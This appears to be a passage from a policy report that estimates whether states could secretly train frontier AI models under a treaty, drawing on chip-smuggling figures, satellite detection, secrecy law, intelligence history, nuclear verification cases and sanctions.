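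For the other estimate, Epoch AI started from the Chinese market, where dealers can sell the chips fairly openly because Chinese law does not forbid it. It multiplied the number of dealers in 2024 (38 to 150) by the number of chips each might sell in a year (about 200 to 12,000), then added an allowance for buyers who did not use a dealer. The median result was about 700,000.

The two results are close, but both are imprecise. The study's main text gives a detection rate of 10% to 80%, while a footnote gives 10% to 60%. For the same set of known cases, a rate of 10% implies eight times as much smuggling as a rate of 80%. The analyst Aqib Zakaria earlier estimated 452,000 H100-equivalents, but that figure is not fully independent of Epoch AI's market estimate because both draw on the same earlier work.

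These cases provide rare direct evidence of the monetary cost of secrecy. One dealer sold about 2,000 chips for $103 million, roughly 106% above the manufacturer's price of about $50 million. Another sold chips worth $180 million for $230 million, a premium of roughly 28%. Even if a state had to pay double for an entire 100,000-chip cluster, the United States or China could afford the extra $3 billion to $5 billion.

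A state might find it harder to gather so many chips in one place. The smuggled chips probably went to many buyers, and large orders attract attention. When one broker arranged a $120 million order for 2,400 chips, Nvidia inspected the installation in person because the order was so large.

### How large a hidden site could be

A cluster also needs a building, and large clusters need cooling equipment that satellites can see. *How to Catch a GPU* compares sites of different sizes.

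| H100-equivalents | Power | Cooling equipment visible from outside |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large chillers, unusual on such a small building |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Chillers like those of a hospital or supermarket |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | Ordinary air-conditioning units, on a site the size of a 12-metre container |

It concludes that outsiders could find most sites of 10,000 H100-equivalents or more if nobody had tried to hide them. If the owner did try, nobody could rule out a hidden site of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents.

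The 10,000 figure is based on a single open-source study, in which Joshua Clymer built a program to recognise data centres in satellite images. The program recognised every data centre above 10 megawatts in the sample and missed all the smaller ones. However, the sample included only four smaller ones, and intelligence agencies may have better methods.

A state can close its airspace to foreign aircraft and withhold its electricity records, but it cannot stop satellites from passing overhead. FAS's *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* recommends satellite images as one of several ways to verify future AI agreements, because permits and company publications alone are not enough.

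Denain and Wu's assumptions show how long hidden clusters would take to train a model.

| H100-equivalents | 10^26 operations | 5×10^26 operations (Grok 4) |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 11–26 months | 5–11 years |
| 100,000 | 5–11 weeks | 5–13 months |
| 500,000 | 1–2 weeks | 5–11 weeks |

A state with 100,000 hidden chips could therefore repeat the Grok 4 run in about a year or less. But if frontier training runs keep growing at their recent pace, its model would be well behind the leaders.

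Being behind the leaders matters less if a treaty holds everyone back. On the same assumptions, 1,000 H100s in a building with cooling equipment like a supermarket's could perform 10^24 operations, the limit Scher and colleagues propose, in five to eleven weeks. A strict limit therefore makes a small hidden cluster more useful to a cheater, and enforcing it would require better detection than enforcing a loose one.

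### The penalty in compute and time

*AI 2040*, a scenario published by the AI Futures Project in July 2026, comes with the most detailed public estimate of what a state could hide. In the scenario, the United States and China delay superintelligence until 2040 by agreeing to put nearly all AI chips into data centres that both can inspect.

A supplement to the scenario estimates, with 80% confidence, that China could obtain between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI compute by diverting chips, without giving the United States unambiguous evidence of cheating. The estimate assumes that China starts a year before the deal and that both countries carry out their plans competently.

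The supplement's median for a secret project is 1.5 million H100-equivalents, before accounting for the chance of detection. The branch of the scenario in which China runs a covert project assumes about 500,000. *Introducing Plan A* (2026), a summary on Astral Codex Ten by a contributor to the scenario, has 1.5% of the world's chips escaping control. Rodriguez and Cox, also summarising the plan, report that about 99% of AI compute sits in large data centres that states could declare.

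The AI Futures Project assumes that the world will have about 200 million H100-equivalents at the start of 2029. A secret project with 500,000 would have 0.25% of them, and one with 1.5 million would have 0.75%. About half of the total would go to AI research, so 500,000 would be about 0.5% of the research compute.

The 200 million is a forecast, but it fits the available data. If 660,000 smuggled H100-equivalents were 3% of the world's total at the end of 2025, the total was about 22 million and would have to roughly double each year to reach 200 million in 2029. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, from an earlier project by the same group, projected growth of 2.25 times a year. Such growth would also make chips that are already hidden less important, since the same 660,000 would be only 0.3% of the 2029 total.

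The scenario's covert project needs more than ten years to reach superintelligence. One reader asked why it would take so long when companies would have been only about a year away without the deal. The AI Futures Project replied that compute is a key driver of progress and the covert project has very little of it.

How long the covert project takes depends heavily on how research speed scales with compute. With 0.5% of the research compute, the project has 200 times less than everyone else. If research speed is proportional to compute raised to the power a, the project needs 200^a years to do what open research does in one. That is about five years if a is 0.3, ten if a is 0.43, fourteen if a is 0.5 and 200 if a is 1. The group's own model is more detailed, but any such forecast has to assume some relationship between compute and research speed, and there is little evidence to show which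 is right.

Delay usually makes a model worth less. For the invented state in the earlier example, V is $50 billion and the break-even premium m* is 23. If each year of delay reduced V by 30%, a three-year delay would bring m* down to zero, even if the chance of exposure stayed the same. That chance would probably rise, since the state would have to keep the secret for longer.

A commenter on *AI 2040* argued that most AI chips break after about five years of use, which would hurt a covert project that could not replace them. The commenter gave no source, but if the figure is roughly right, a ten-year project would need a second hidden supply of chips.

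### Better algorithms

The main objection to these estimates is that better algorithms let a small cluster do the work of a large one. A secret project can copy an algorithm much more easily than obtain a million chips. The scenario's rules would require companies to publish their research, so the project could read nearly all of it.

If the recent improvement of about threefold a year continued, 500,000 chips could do the work of 100 million after just under five years. The covert project would then have as much effective compute as all the world's open research had at the start. The open projects would also have advanced by then, unless the treaty had stopped them.

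The AI Futures Project accepts much of this, so its plan tries to slow work on algorithms and lets AI improve mainly through more computing power. Secret projects cannot copy other people's chips as they can published algorithms. The group also argues that companies will spend less on new algorithms if they must publish them. According to a commenter, one of the scenario's authors has since said on a podcast that most of the slowdown would have to come from regulation, because publication alone might not discourage research enough.

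Another commenter doubted that regulators could slow this progress by more than a factor of two. At half the recent rate, the covert project would need nearly ten years to close the 200-fold gap, which is about as long as the scenario allows. If regulators slowed progress by less than that, the project could catch up before the deal had served its purpose.

The same commenter proposed dismantling the factories that make advanced chips. That would stop a covert project from replacing its hardware, but it would also leave everyone else with less hardware. The AI Futures Project replied that 100,000 hidden chips might matter a great deal if the world had given up data centres, though they would give little advantage while data centres were plentiful.

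### The United States, China and smaller states

The United States has the easiest access to chips. Nvidia and most of the largest AI companies are American, and the Defense Production Act lets presidents require manufacturers to fill government orders first. A secret American training run could use machines that the government or its contractors already owned, so it might lose little time or compute if foreign inspectors could not check how those machines were used.

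A new national project would be slower. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) argues that critical infrastructure takes years to build, and that a project begun late might have to run on hardware that China had already compromised. Taiwan still makes most of the best chips, and a Chinese blockade could cut off the supply.

China can provide land, power and staff at least as easily as the United States, but has far less compute to spare. A hidden project would take chips from companies that are already short of them. It is also unclear how much the Chinese government wants such a project. Chan (2026), a China specialist at the Brookings Institution, told Congress that Chinese policymakers mainly want AI to improve many industries and services, and that artificial general intelligence is not their goal. The government also does not seem to be spending unusually large sums on AI. Recorded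 Future (2025), a security company, estimated that China's central government funding for AI was probably slightly below American federal funding.

Few states, if any, besides the United States and China could do much large-scale training in secret. Astral Codex Ten makes the broader claim that no other country can do much with AI at all, which is too sweeping because companies in Taiwan, the Netherlands and South Korea control essential parts of the chip supply. Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates have the money, land and energy for a large cluster, but they buy their best chips under American export licences, and Washington could refuse the next order.

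At $30,000 to $50,000 per chip, a cluster of 10,000 chips would cost a smaller state $300 million to $500 million, and a cluster of 1,000 would cost $30 million to $50 million. Dozens of governments could afford the smaller cluster. If better algorithms made 1,000 chips enough to train a dangerous model, the price and the size of the building would do little to stop those governments.

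## Secrecy law at home and intelligence services abroad

A government that has the chips and a site for a secret training run must still prevent its staff from disclosing it. It can prosecute those who do, but it must also hide the run from foreign intelligence services, which use satellites, intercepted communications and recruited agents. A company hiding a run from a regulator seldom faces all of these methods on the same scale.

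### Classified work and the Espionage Act

California law protects an engineer who tells the state's attorney general that a large AI developer left a model out of its risk summaries, but an engineer on a classified federal project who told the same official about it could go to prison.

The US government classifies information as Confidential, Secret or Top Secret, depending on how much damage disclosure could do. To see it, a person needs a reason to know it and a security clearance, which the government grants after a background investigation. The most sensitive programmes also have compartments, each with its own list of approved people, so a Top Secret clearance alone does not give access. Compartments reduce the number of people who know a secret, which is N in the leak model described earlier.

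Staff with security clearances sign lifelong secrecy agreements, and courts enforce them strictly. In *Snepp v. United States* (1980), the Supreme Court let the government take a former CIA officer's earnings from a book he had published without the agency's permission. It did so even though the government conceded, for the purposes of the case, that the book revealed nothing classified.

The Espionage Act of 1917 allows up to ten years in prison for each unauthorised disclosure of national defence information, and life imprisonment or death for some disclosures to foreign governments. Prosecutors do not have to prove that a leaker wanted to harm the country, and courts have not accepted public benefit as a defence. In 2018 a judge sentenced Reality Winner, an NSA contractor, to five years and three months for sending a news website one report on Russian election hacking. Jack Teixeira, an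 air national guardsman who posted classified documents online, received 15 years in 2024. By contrast, Daniel Kokotajlo risked losing only money when he refused to sign OpenAI's exit agreement.

A 2009 executive order forbids officials from classifying information to hide a breach of the law. But an employee who thinks officials have done this has to challenge the classification through official channels, and can still be prosecuted for telling a reporter.

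### Reporting routes for intelligence staff

The main whistleblower law for federal employees does not cover the intelligence agencies. Under a separate 1998 law, their staff and contractors can report an "urgent concern" to an inspector general, who has 14 days to decide whether it seems credible. The head of the agency then has seven days to send the complaint to the intelligence committees of Congress.

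An urgent concern can be a serious breach of the law, but not a difference of opinion about policy. If a president had lawfully approved a secret training run, an employee who reported that it might cause a catastrophe would probably not be protected. SB 53 would protect a safety researcher at a private company who reported the same danger.

The route can also fail when the complaint concerns the head of government. In August 2019 the intelligence community's inspector general found a complaint about President Trump's dealings with Ukraine urgent and credible. The acting director of national intelligence withheld it from Congress after government lawyers advised that it did not meet the legal definition of an urgent concern. Congress received it only after its existence became public.

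A 2014 law forbids agencies to retaliate against staff who use these channels, but it leaves enforcement to the executive branch. The Supreme Court has also held that outside bodies generally cannot review the merits of a decision to revoke a security clearance, which employees need to do their jobs.

A government could expand these routes without making them public. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) recommends that a government-led AI project have emergency channels, formal ways to dissent and stronger whistleblower protection. Staff would also have to report at regular intervals, and whenever training passed a set amount of compute or produced a worrying capability. These measures might catch violations of the project's own rules, but would do little if its leaders had decided to break a treaty.

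### China's state-secrets law

China's definition of a state secret is broad and can include economic and scientific information. A revision of its state-secrets law, in force since 1 May 2024, added rules for "work secrets", which are not state secrets but could do harm if leaked. An official who is unsure whether a fact is secret therefore has more reason to say nothing.

People with access to state secrets need permission to travel abroad, and some restrictions continue for a set period after they leave the job. Under the criminal law, supplying secrets to foreigners can bring life imprisonment, or death in the worst cases. In 2016 state television reported that a court had sentenced Huang Yu, a computer technician, to death for selling about 150,000 classified documents.

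A Chinese engineer can complain to superiors or to Communist Party inspectors, but cannot turn to an independent legislature, court or newspaper. Public leaks are therefore less likely than in the United States. The remaining danger for the Chinese government is that an engineer will talk to a foreign intelligence service.

### Slower hiring and less scrutiny

Secrecy also makes the work harder. According to AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* (2025), a standard government background check can take months or years. Suppose vetting delays the invented state's project by six months. If the project's value falls by 30% a year, as in the earlier example, the break-even premium m* drops from 23 to about 17 before the state buys any chips.

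Many of the best candidates might never pass vetting. AI Frontiers reports that nearly half of top-tier AI researchers are originally from China. *America's Superintelligence Project* cites a senior researcher at an American company as saying that well over half of the company's researchers were born abroad. The paper, which relies largely on unnamed interviewees, favours tighter security but still warns that such vetting slows research and frustrates researchers. It suggests expanding an existing scheme that lets foreign specialists work at US national laboratories. A Chinese project would probably lose fewer people to vetting, since it could draw mainly on Chinese citizens.

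Some candidates would refuse the conditions. Dean Ball, a policy researcher, told AI Frontiers that top engineers ordered to live in rural North Dakota would go to a startup instead. Sella Nevo, who led a RAND study on protecting AI models from theft, thinks only the small groups that handle the finished model would need the strictest isolation. Isolating only those groups would work if the aim were to prevent theft, but to hide the existence of a run, a government would have to control everyone who knew about it.

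Compartmentalizing secret work can slow down the people doing it. In *Surely You're Joking, Mr. Feynman!* (1985), the physicist Richard Feynman recalls young soldiers on the Manhattan Project at Los Alamos who ran calculations on punched-card machines without knowing what the calculations were for. They solved three problems in nine months. After Feynman got permission to tell them the purpose, they solved nine in three months. They had also improved their methods, so secrecy does not explain the whole ninefold difference, but Feynman thought that knowing the purpose had made them inventive.

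He also describes a more dangerous failure at the uranium plant in Oak Ridge, Tennessee, where staff did not know how much enriched uranium they could safely keep in one place because the army had not told them what the uranium was for. A visiting physicist from Los Alamos noticed the danger. An AI project could make a similar mistake if it barred people who found a fault in a model from warning the people using it.

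Secret work can also duplicate other work. In the early 1970s, mathematicians at GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, invented public-key cryptography, which now protects most internet traffic. American academics invented it again a few years later and published it. GCHQ did not reveal its own work until 1997. A secret AI project could read what others published, which would be an advantage, but outsiders could not check its results or tell its researchers that an experiment had already failed.

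### What foreign services can do

A regulator relies mostly on documents, interviews and tips. The European AI Office had about 125 staff in 2025 and cannot tap phones or recruit spies. The most capable state hacking teams each have more than 1,000 people, according to AI Frontiers. They can work for years on one target while other officers recruit its employees or tamper with equipment being shipped to it.

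Foreign intelligence services also spy on AI companies. *America's Superintelligence Project* claims that Chinese intelligence has almost certainly penetrated all the leading American developers. It also argues that China may sometimes know more about their progress than the US government does, because American agencies are not allowed to spy on American companies in the same way. A foreign service that discovered a company's undeclared training run would usually have little reason to tell regulators, and might prefer to copy the work quietly.

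Under a treaty, however, rival governments would want to know about every large training run in each other's countries, whether a company or the state had ordered it. An American company's illegal run would then attract some of the same attention as a government project.

Spying does not always succeed. *The New York Times* reported in 2017 that China had killed or imprisoned at least 18 CIA sources between 2010 and 2012, which badly damaged the agency's network there. Intelligence services also make false accusations. Before the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American and British agencies wrongly concluded that the country had active weapons of mass destruction programmes. If a state expects to be falsely accused even when it obeys a treaty, obeying is worth less to it, which lowers W and raises the premium it would pay to cheat.

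### Large secret programmes

Past weapons programmes give some idea of how long a state can keep a large project secret, and from whom.

| Programme | People | How long it stayed hidden | Who found out, and how |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manhattan Project | Nearly 129,000 at its peak | About three years from the public, hardly at all from the Soviet Union | Soviet intelligence, through spies among the scientists |
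| Biopreparat, Soviet biological weapons | About 30,000 | About 15 years | British intelligence, when a director defected in 1989 |
| Natanz, Iranian uranium enrichment | No reliable public figure | About two years | Western intelligence, probably, before an Iranian opposition group named it in 2002 |
| Fordow, Iranian uranium enrichment | No reliable public figure | At least two years from the public | Western intelligence, by methods it has not fully explained |
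| Syrian reactor | No reliable public figure | About six years | Israeli intelligence, reportedly with photographs from an official's computer |

The American public learned of the Manhattan Project when the United States bombed Hiroshima in August 1945. As a senator, Harry Truman had tried to investigate its spending, but the secretary of war persuaded him to stop. He received a full account only after he became president.

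An army history counts more than 1,500 cases of loose talk or leaked information after September 1943. That is roughly five cases per 1,000 people each year, fifty times the middle leak rate used earlier, yet none revealed the bomb to the public. Wartime censors controlled the press, and security officers traced many of the leaks. A rumour exposes a secret only if it reaches someone who understands it and can act on it, so the number of people who talk is a poor guide to the chance of exposure.

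Soviet intelligence had spies who understood the work. It received reports on British bomb research in 1941, before the American project had properly begun. At Los Alamos, the physicist Klaus Fuchs gave it a detailed description of the plutonium bomb, and at least three other people there spied for the Soviets. American codebreakers identified Fuchs only in 1949, the year the Soviet Union tested a bomb of the same design.

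Most of the Manhattan Project spies acted out of political conviction, and their theft probably sped up the Soviet bomb, according to *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance*. The paper attributes the theft to poor coordination between several security agencies and the wartime need to hire whatever scientists were available. It adds that the project's leaders cared more about avoiding political oversight at home than about stopping foreign spies. A government that hid an AI training run from its own legislature might have the same priorities.

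Stalin kept his spies' reports secret because he wanted to copy the bomb. If a rival finds a state's secret AI training run and decides to copy it rather than expose it, the state loses some of its lead, which lowers V, but may avoid the sanctions or attack included in the exposure loss, L. If a treaty bans the run, the rival has more reason to expose it.

The Soviet organisation Biopreparat is a closer parallel to secret training under a treaty. The Soviet Union had signed the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans biological weapons but provides for no routine inspections. From about 1974 it developed them anyway through Biopreparat, which was officially a civilian pharmaceutical organisation. Satellites could photograph the buildings, but many looked like vaccine plants.

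In October 1989 Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain during a visit to Paris. Britain and the United States confronted the Soviet government privately the following year. Ken Alibek, Biopreparat's deputy head, defected to the United States in 1992 and described a much larger programme, as he recounts in *Biohazard* (1999).

One decisive leak among 30,000 people over 15 years is a rate of about two per million person-years, half of Grimes's lowest rate. At that rate, a team of 2,000 would have less than a 1% chance of a leak in two years, compared with 33% at the middle rate. The low rate probably makes the secrecy look stronger than it was, because many of the staff did not know the programme's real purpose and Soviet scientists could rarely travel abroad. Still, a state that controls its people this tightly faces much more risk from outsiders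 than from its own employees.

### Hidden nuclear sites

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspects nuclear sites for the United Nations, but it has seldom found a secret one on its own. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) looks at the four countries where the IAEA had investigated secret sites, and finds that its normal procedures were not the main source of the discovery in any of them. In Syria, North Korea and Iran, the IAEA acted mainly on tips from national intelligence agencies. In Iraq, it had special powers after the 1991 Gulf War.

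An Iranian opposition group usually gets the credit for exposing Natanz, which it announced in August 2002. Baker finds it more convincing that American intelligence had already told the IAEA. Iran told the agency about Fordow, which lies inside a mountain, in September 2009, reportedly because it had learned that Western services knew about the site. The American, British and French leaders announced it a few days later. American officials said they had watched the site for years, so a discovery can become public long after intelligence services make it.

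Syria started building its reactor in about 2001, with North Korean help, and disguised the building so it did not look like a reactor from above. Israeli agents reportedly copied photographs of the interior from a Syrian official's computer in 2007, and Israel bombed the site that September. Western agencies told the IAEA about the reactor only after the bombing. The IAEA concluded in 2011 that the building had "very likely" been a reactor.

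The agency did not design its older inspection system to look for secret sites, and the system missed them in Iran, Iraq, Libya and Syria. A stronger version from the late 1990s lets inspectors visit many more places. Baker found no known major failure of this version, but also found that it had faced almost no serious test, because only Iran is known to have pursued a weapons programme while following its rules.

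### Covert facilities in the nuclear-latency data

*Almost nuclear* (Fuhrmann and Tkach, 2015) covers a larger set of cases. It presents data on nuclear latency, the ability to make nuclear weapons whether or not a state does so. Fuhrmann and Tkach looked for every plant that enriched uranium or separated plutonium between 1939 and 2012, and found 241 in 31 countries. In 21 of those countries (68%), the government had built at least one plant in secret. A later version, *Nuclear Latency Dataset* (Fuhrmann, 2016), contains 253 plants.

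The data show that governments often try to hide such plants, but not how often they succeed. Fuhrmann and Tkach included a plant only if at least two independent sources confirmed it, so the data include only secret plants that were eventually revealed. They ruled a country out when at least five sources indicated that it had never pursued such a plant, so a country that had hidden one perfectly could have been ruled out by mistake.

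If governments built 100 secret plants and outsiders found 60, a list made from public records would contain only those 60, and the detection rate would look like 100% instead of 60%. The error is worse for recent plants because outsiders have had less time to find them. Fuhrmann and Tkach accept that some plants may still be secret, and think these are most likely to be recent ones in states suspected of seeking weapons.

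Even an eventual discovery may come too late. South Africa built six nuclear bombs and dismantled them before President F. W. de Klerk revealed them in 1993. Other countries had long suspected the programme, but he was the first to confirm that it had produced weapons.

### Short runs and long projects

The known cases took about two to 15 years to come out. Suppose discovery follows the same kind of formula as leaks, with an average wait of five years, so that the chance of discovery within t years is 1 − exp(−t/5). For the invented state, m* is 47 − 80p, which gives these results if nothing else changes.

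| Length of project | Chance of discovery, p | Break-even premium, m* |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 18% | 32 |
| 3 years | 45% | 11 |
| 10 years | 86% | −22 |

If secrecy had no downsides, the state would gain from hiding a project that lasts up to about 4.4 years. Foreign intelligence would therefore be a much greater threat to the covert project in *AI 2040*, which needs more than ten years, than to a single training run that takes a few months on chips the state already has. The true average time to discovery is probably longer than five years, because undiscovered cases are missing, though intelligence services may have known about some sites long before they became public.

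One commenter on the *AI 2040* plan was more optimistic about detection, and thought that espionage would be more than 70% likely to uncover a covert project if the great powers had already dismantled their most advanced chip-making machines. That would put the invented state's m* below −9. The 70% figure is a guess, and it assumes an unusually determined effort to find covert projects.

### Nuclear lessons for data centres

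Enriching uranium scatters distinctive particles, which nuclear inspectors can collect long afterwards. At three suspected sites in Iran, the IAEA found particles of processed uranium that the Iranian government struggled to explain. Baker sees no obvious equivalent for AI. A data centre gives off heat but no radioactive traces, and looks much like other industrial buildings. Even if inspectors found a hidden cluster, they might not be able to tell what it had trained the month before.

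Foreign intelligence services would also have less time to detect secret training than they have had to detect secret weapons programs. Russia spent about five years developing a missile that broke a 1987 treaty before the United States accused it of a violation. The United States still had time to respond because Russia had not finished testing the missile. In five years, a state with a large hidden cluster could complete many training runs.

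Nuclear sites also get easier to hide when more of the enrichment is done in advance. Iran began stockpiling uranium enriched to 60% in April 2021. Reaching that level takes more than 90% of the work of making weapons-grade material, so a secret site could finish the enrichment with less equipment, as Iran Watch's *Iran's Nuclear Timetable* points out. Similarly, a state that started from a capable model might need only a small hidden cluster to train it further.

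*How to Catch a GPU* gives an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centres above 10 megawatts worldwide, fewer than one might expect, though this counts only buildings labelled as data centres. Intercepted signals and ground sensors would probably not help much in finding the smaller clusters that satellites miss. Baker and colleagues suggest combining satellite images, suppliers' records, social media posts and inspections, but they expect that a well-guarded underwater or otherwise hidden site would still be hard to find.

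AI chips are easier to track than uranium in one respect, because few companies make them. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) therefore recommends tracking chips from the factory onwards instead of relying on a search for secret buildings. It notes that developers can increasingly split one training run across many sites, which makes searching for one large building less useful. Tracking works best for chips made after it begins, and would miss chips that had already disappeared.

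Chip records cannot show whether a declared data centre is doing what its owner claims, but the people who work there may know. Scher and Thiergart expect whistleblower programmes and staff interviews to be effective, partly because they can cover many kinds of claim. For these to work in a classified project, a treaty would have to require each government to exempt reports to the inspectors from its secrecy laws. Staff would also have to trust the exemption, and an engineer whose family remained in the country might not.

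## Sanctions, sabotage and military force against states

A company that breaks an AI law faces penalties already set out in law, and it can lose no more than it is worth. A state that breaks a treaty faces whatever other governments choose to do, from a diplomatic protest to war. Their choice depends on how much they trade with the state, whether it has nuclear weapons and whether they need its help with something else. India tested nuclear weapons in 1998, and the United States lifted most of the resulting sanctions within four years. Sanctions over Iran's nuclear programme have probably cost the country hundreds of billions of dollars, although it has never tested a nuclear weapon.

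For the invented state in the earlier example, which has a 30% chance of exposure, the break-even premium m* is 32 − 0.3L, where L is the exposure loss in billions of dollars. At the original L of $30 billion, m* is 23. It falls to zero when L reaches about $107 billion.

### What the draft agreement provides for

The agreement that Scher and colleagues propose covers most of the ways in which other states could respond.

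| Consequence of exposure | Provision in the draft |
|---|---|
| Trade and financial sanctions | The Executive Council can call for them (Article XI) |
| Loss of chips | The Council can make a violator give up AI hardware (Article XI), and members normally refuse to sell chips to non-members (Article VI) |
| Sabotage | Members can use cyberattacks as a last resort (Article XII) |
| Military attack | Members can seize or destroy AI hardware as a last resort (Article XII) |
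| Rivals resume training | Not a penalty, but members can withdraw with 12 months' notice if they first give up their large chip clusters (Article XV) |

The Executive Council would start with two members, the United States and China. Inspecting a suspected site at short notice would require consensus on the Council, so either country could block an inspection of its own territory. Any other member country would have 24 hours to let the inspectors in.

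But the veto would not protect the two countries from each other. Article XII lets a single member use sabotage or force if it has "credible evidence" that someone is trying to build superintelligence, and the Council reviews the action afterwards. Except in an emergency, members are supposed to try measures such as sanctions, visa bans or an appeal to the UN Security Council first. They also promise not to retaliate against an attack that meets the article's conditions, but a nuclear-armed state that had just lost a data centre might break that promise.

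### The cost of sanctions to Iran

Iran is the best-studied case of heavy sanctions over a weapons programme. Economists often estimate the damage by comparing Iran with a "synthetic" Iran, a weighted average of other countries whose economies moved like Iran's before sanctions tightened in 2011 and 2012. The gap that opens afterwards is the estimated cost.

Using this method, Gharehgozli (2017), in *An estimation of the economic cost of recent sanctions on Iran*, found that sanctions reduced Iran's real output by more than 17% between 2011 and 2014. Zamani (2024), in *Does The Trillion-Dollar Cost of Sanctions Matter for Iranian Economic Development?*, put the loss from 2011 to 2022 at $1.2 trillion, which is about $100 billion a year, or 23% of Iran's economic capacity. Iran's Chamber of Commerce, whose members would gain from an end to sanctions, helped fund Zamani's study. Zamani also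 cites an estimate by Adeli and colleagues that Iran lost an average of $74 billion of exports a year from 2012 to 2018.

Laudati and Pesaran (2021), in *Identifying the Effects of Sanctions on the Iranian Economy using Newspaper Coverage*, object that Iran has faced sanctions of some kind since 1979, so there is no clean "before" period and no clear choice of countries to compare it with. They measured the intensity of sanctions by how much six leading newspapers wrote about them. On their estimate, Iran's economy grew by 3% a year between 1989 and 2020 and could have grown by 4–5% without sanctions. Over 30 years, that difference would leave output 25–44% smaller than it could have been. They could not separate the direct effect of sanctions from the corruption and waste that sanctions encouraged, and their analysis left about 83% of the variation in growth unexplained.

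INSM (2026), a German employers' lobby group, gives a much higher figure. It estimates that lifting the European Union's sanctions alone would eventually raise Iran's output by more than 80%, though it also blames economic mismanagement for the country's condition.

Losses of this size would change the invented state's decision. If exposure cost it $100 billion, which is Zamani's estimate of Iran's loss in one year, m* would fall from 23 to 2. If exposure cost $1.2 trillion, hiding would stop being worthwhile once the probability of exposure reached about 4%, even if secrecy were free.

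Iran kept enriching uranium anyway and found ways around some of the sanctions. Laudati and Pesaran cite a study of the years 2006 to 2011 in which Iranian exporters redirected two-thirds of their sanctioned non-oil exports to other countries.

### States that never start

The political scientist Nicholas Miller argues in *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions* (2014) that the threat of sanctions deters governments from starting nuclear weapons programmes. A government that depends heavily on the United States for trade or protection, and believes the threat, does not start a programme, so nobody records a case in which sanctions worked. The governments that go ahead are mostly isolated ones with less to lose, and sanctions usually fail to stop them. Cases of defiance such as Iran's are therefore misleading evidence about whether sanctions work.

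Suppose 20 governments want a nuclear bomb. Fifteen depend on the United States and never try, because they fear sanctions. The other five go ahead, and sanctions stop one of them. Imposed sanctions would then have a success rate of one in five, even though sanctions or the fear of them had stopped 16 of the 20 governments.

Miller thinks the threat of sanctions became credible in the late 1970s, after Congress passed laws that required them. Nearly a dozen countries began nuclear weapons programmes between 1960 and 1980, and only a couple have done so since, according to Brown University's profile *Nicholas Miller*. He tested the argument on countries around the world from 1950 to 2000 and studied South Korea and Taiwan, which gave up programmes they had begun. Reviewing his later book for ISSF, Julia MacDonald found his case for sanctions convincing.

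The decline may have other causes. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty came into force in 1970. Countries that depend on the United States often also have American military protection, so they have less need for a bomb. This second reason matters for AI because American protection would not replace the economic benefits a government might expect from a powerful model.

It is also hard to agree on which sanctions succeeded. Zamani counts nine successes and three failures among countries that faced sanctions over nuclear weapons, and treats Iran as undecided. But the nine successes include South Africa, which built its bombs despite the sanctions, and Iraq, whose programme ended after it lost a war.

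Sanctions also deter a government only if it expects to avoid them by complying. CNAS (2019), an American security think tank, argues that the United States has badly damaged this expectation by how it treated Iraq, North Korea, Iran and Libya. Libya gave up its nuclear programme in 2003, and eight years later NATO aircraft helped rebels overthrow its leader. A government that expects punishment either way gains less from complying, which lowers W.

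### Lost chips and a broken treaty

Taking away a state's chips would be a more direct punishment. According to Epoch AI, China had around two million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. Replacing them all would cost $60 billion to $100 billion at the cluster prices used earlier, and China would have to do without them in the meantime. The United States has several times as many, so it would lose more.

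An embargo on new chips works more slowly, because a state can keep using its old ones for a few years. The draft would also let non-members rent chips in member countries over the internet, under supervision. Scher and colleagues suggest that members could ban these rentals if necessary.

Exposure could also destroy the treaty. In 2019 the United States left the 1987 missile treaty after accusing Russia of breaking it. If a secret AI project were exposed, rivals might resume training openly. The cheating state would then face competitors with far more chips than it had hidden, and might soon lose its lead.

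How much a new AI race would hurt a state depends on the state. The United States has the most computing power and would start in the strongest position, while China would start behind. A government that joined the treaty because it feared human extinction would see a new race as a terrible loss, but so would the governments threatening to start one. Their threat is therefore less credible than a threat of sanctions.

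The draft is meant to prevent a collapse by making withdrawal unattractive. A state that leaves must give up its large chip clusters and can still be attacked if it pursues superintelligence. Scher and colleagues concede that these penalties may fail to deter a state, as happened when North Korea left the Non-Proliferation Treaty and accepted UN sanctions rather than stop building nuclear weapons.

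### Attacks on Iran's nuclear sites

Foreign governments sabotaged Iran's nuclear program before they bombed it. By 2010, Stuxnet, a computer worm that the United States and Israel reportedly built, had destroyed many of the centrifuges Iran used to enrich uranium.

In June 2025 the IAEA found Iran in breach of its obligations. Israel began bombing within hours, according to CSIS's *Damage to Iran’s Nuclear Program*, but it had no weapon that could reach the underground site at Fordow. American aircraft attacked Fordow, Natanz and Isfahan on 22 June, as the IAEA's *Update on Developments in Iran (5)* (2025) confirmed. The sudden loss of power at Natanz probably disabled about 15,000 centrifuges, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025).

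Officials disagreed about how far the attacks had set back Iran's nuclear program. The Arms Control Association's *Israel and U.S. Strike Iran’s Nuclear Program* reports that Rafael Grossi, the head of the IAEA, thought Iran could resume enrichment in a "matter of months". The Pentagon estimated a setback of one to two years, and Israel's atomic energy commission said "many years".

The United States and Israel attacked Iran again on 28 February 2026. Their first strikes killed the country's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, according to Asharq Al-Awsat (2026). The war was continuing in November and had killed at least 8,000 people, according to The New Arab's *UN unable to inspect Iran nuclear sites after US-Israeli attacks*. The attacks seem to have done less damage to the nuclear sites than those in 2025. In early March the IAEA saw damage to entrance buildings at Natanz (Washington Examiner,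 *UN nuclear watchdog says Iran nuclear site damaged in strikes*, 2026). It saw no damage to buildings that held nuclear material (AFP, *UN watchdog says no damage to Iran sites housing nuclear material*, 2026).

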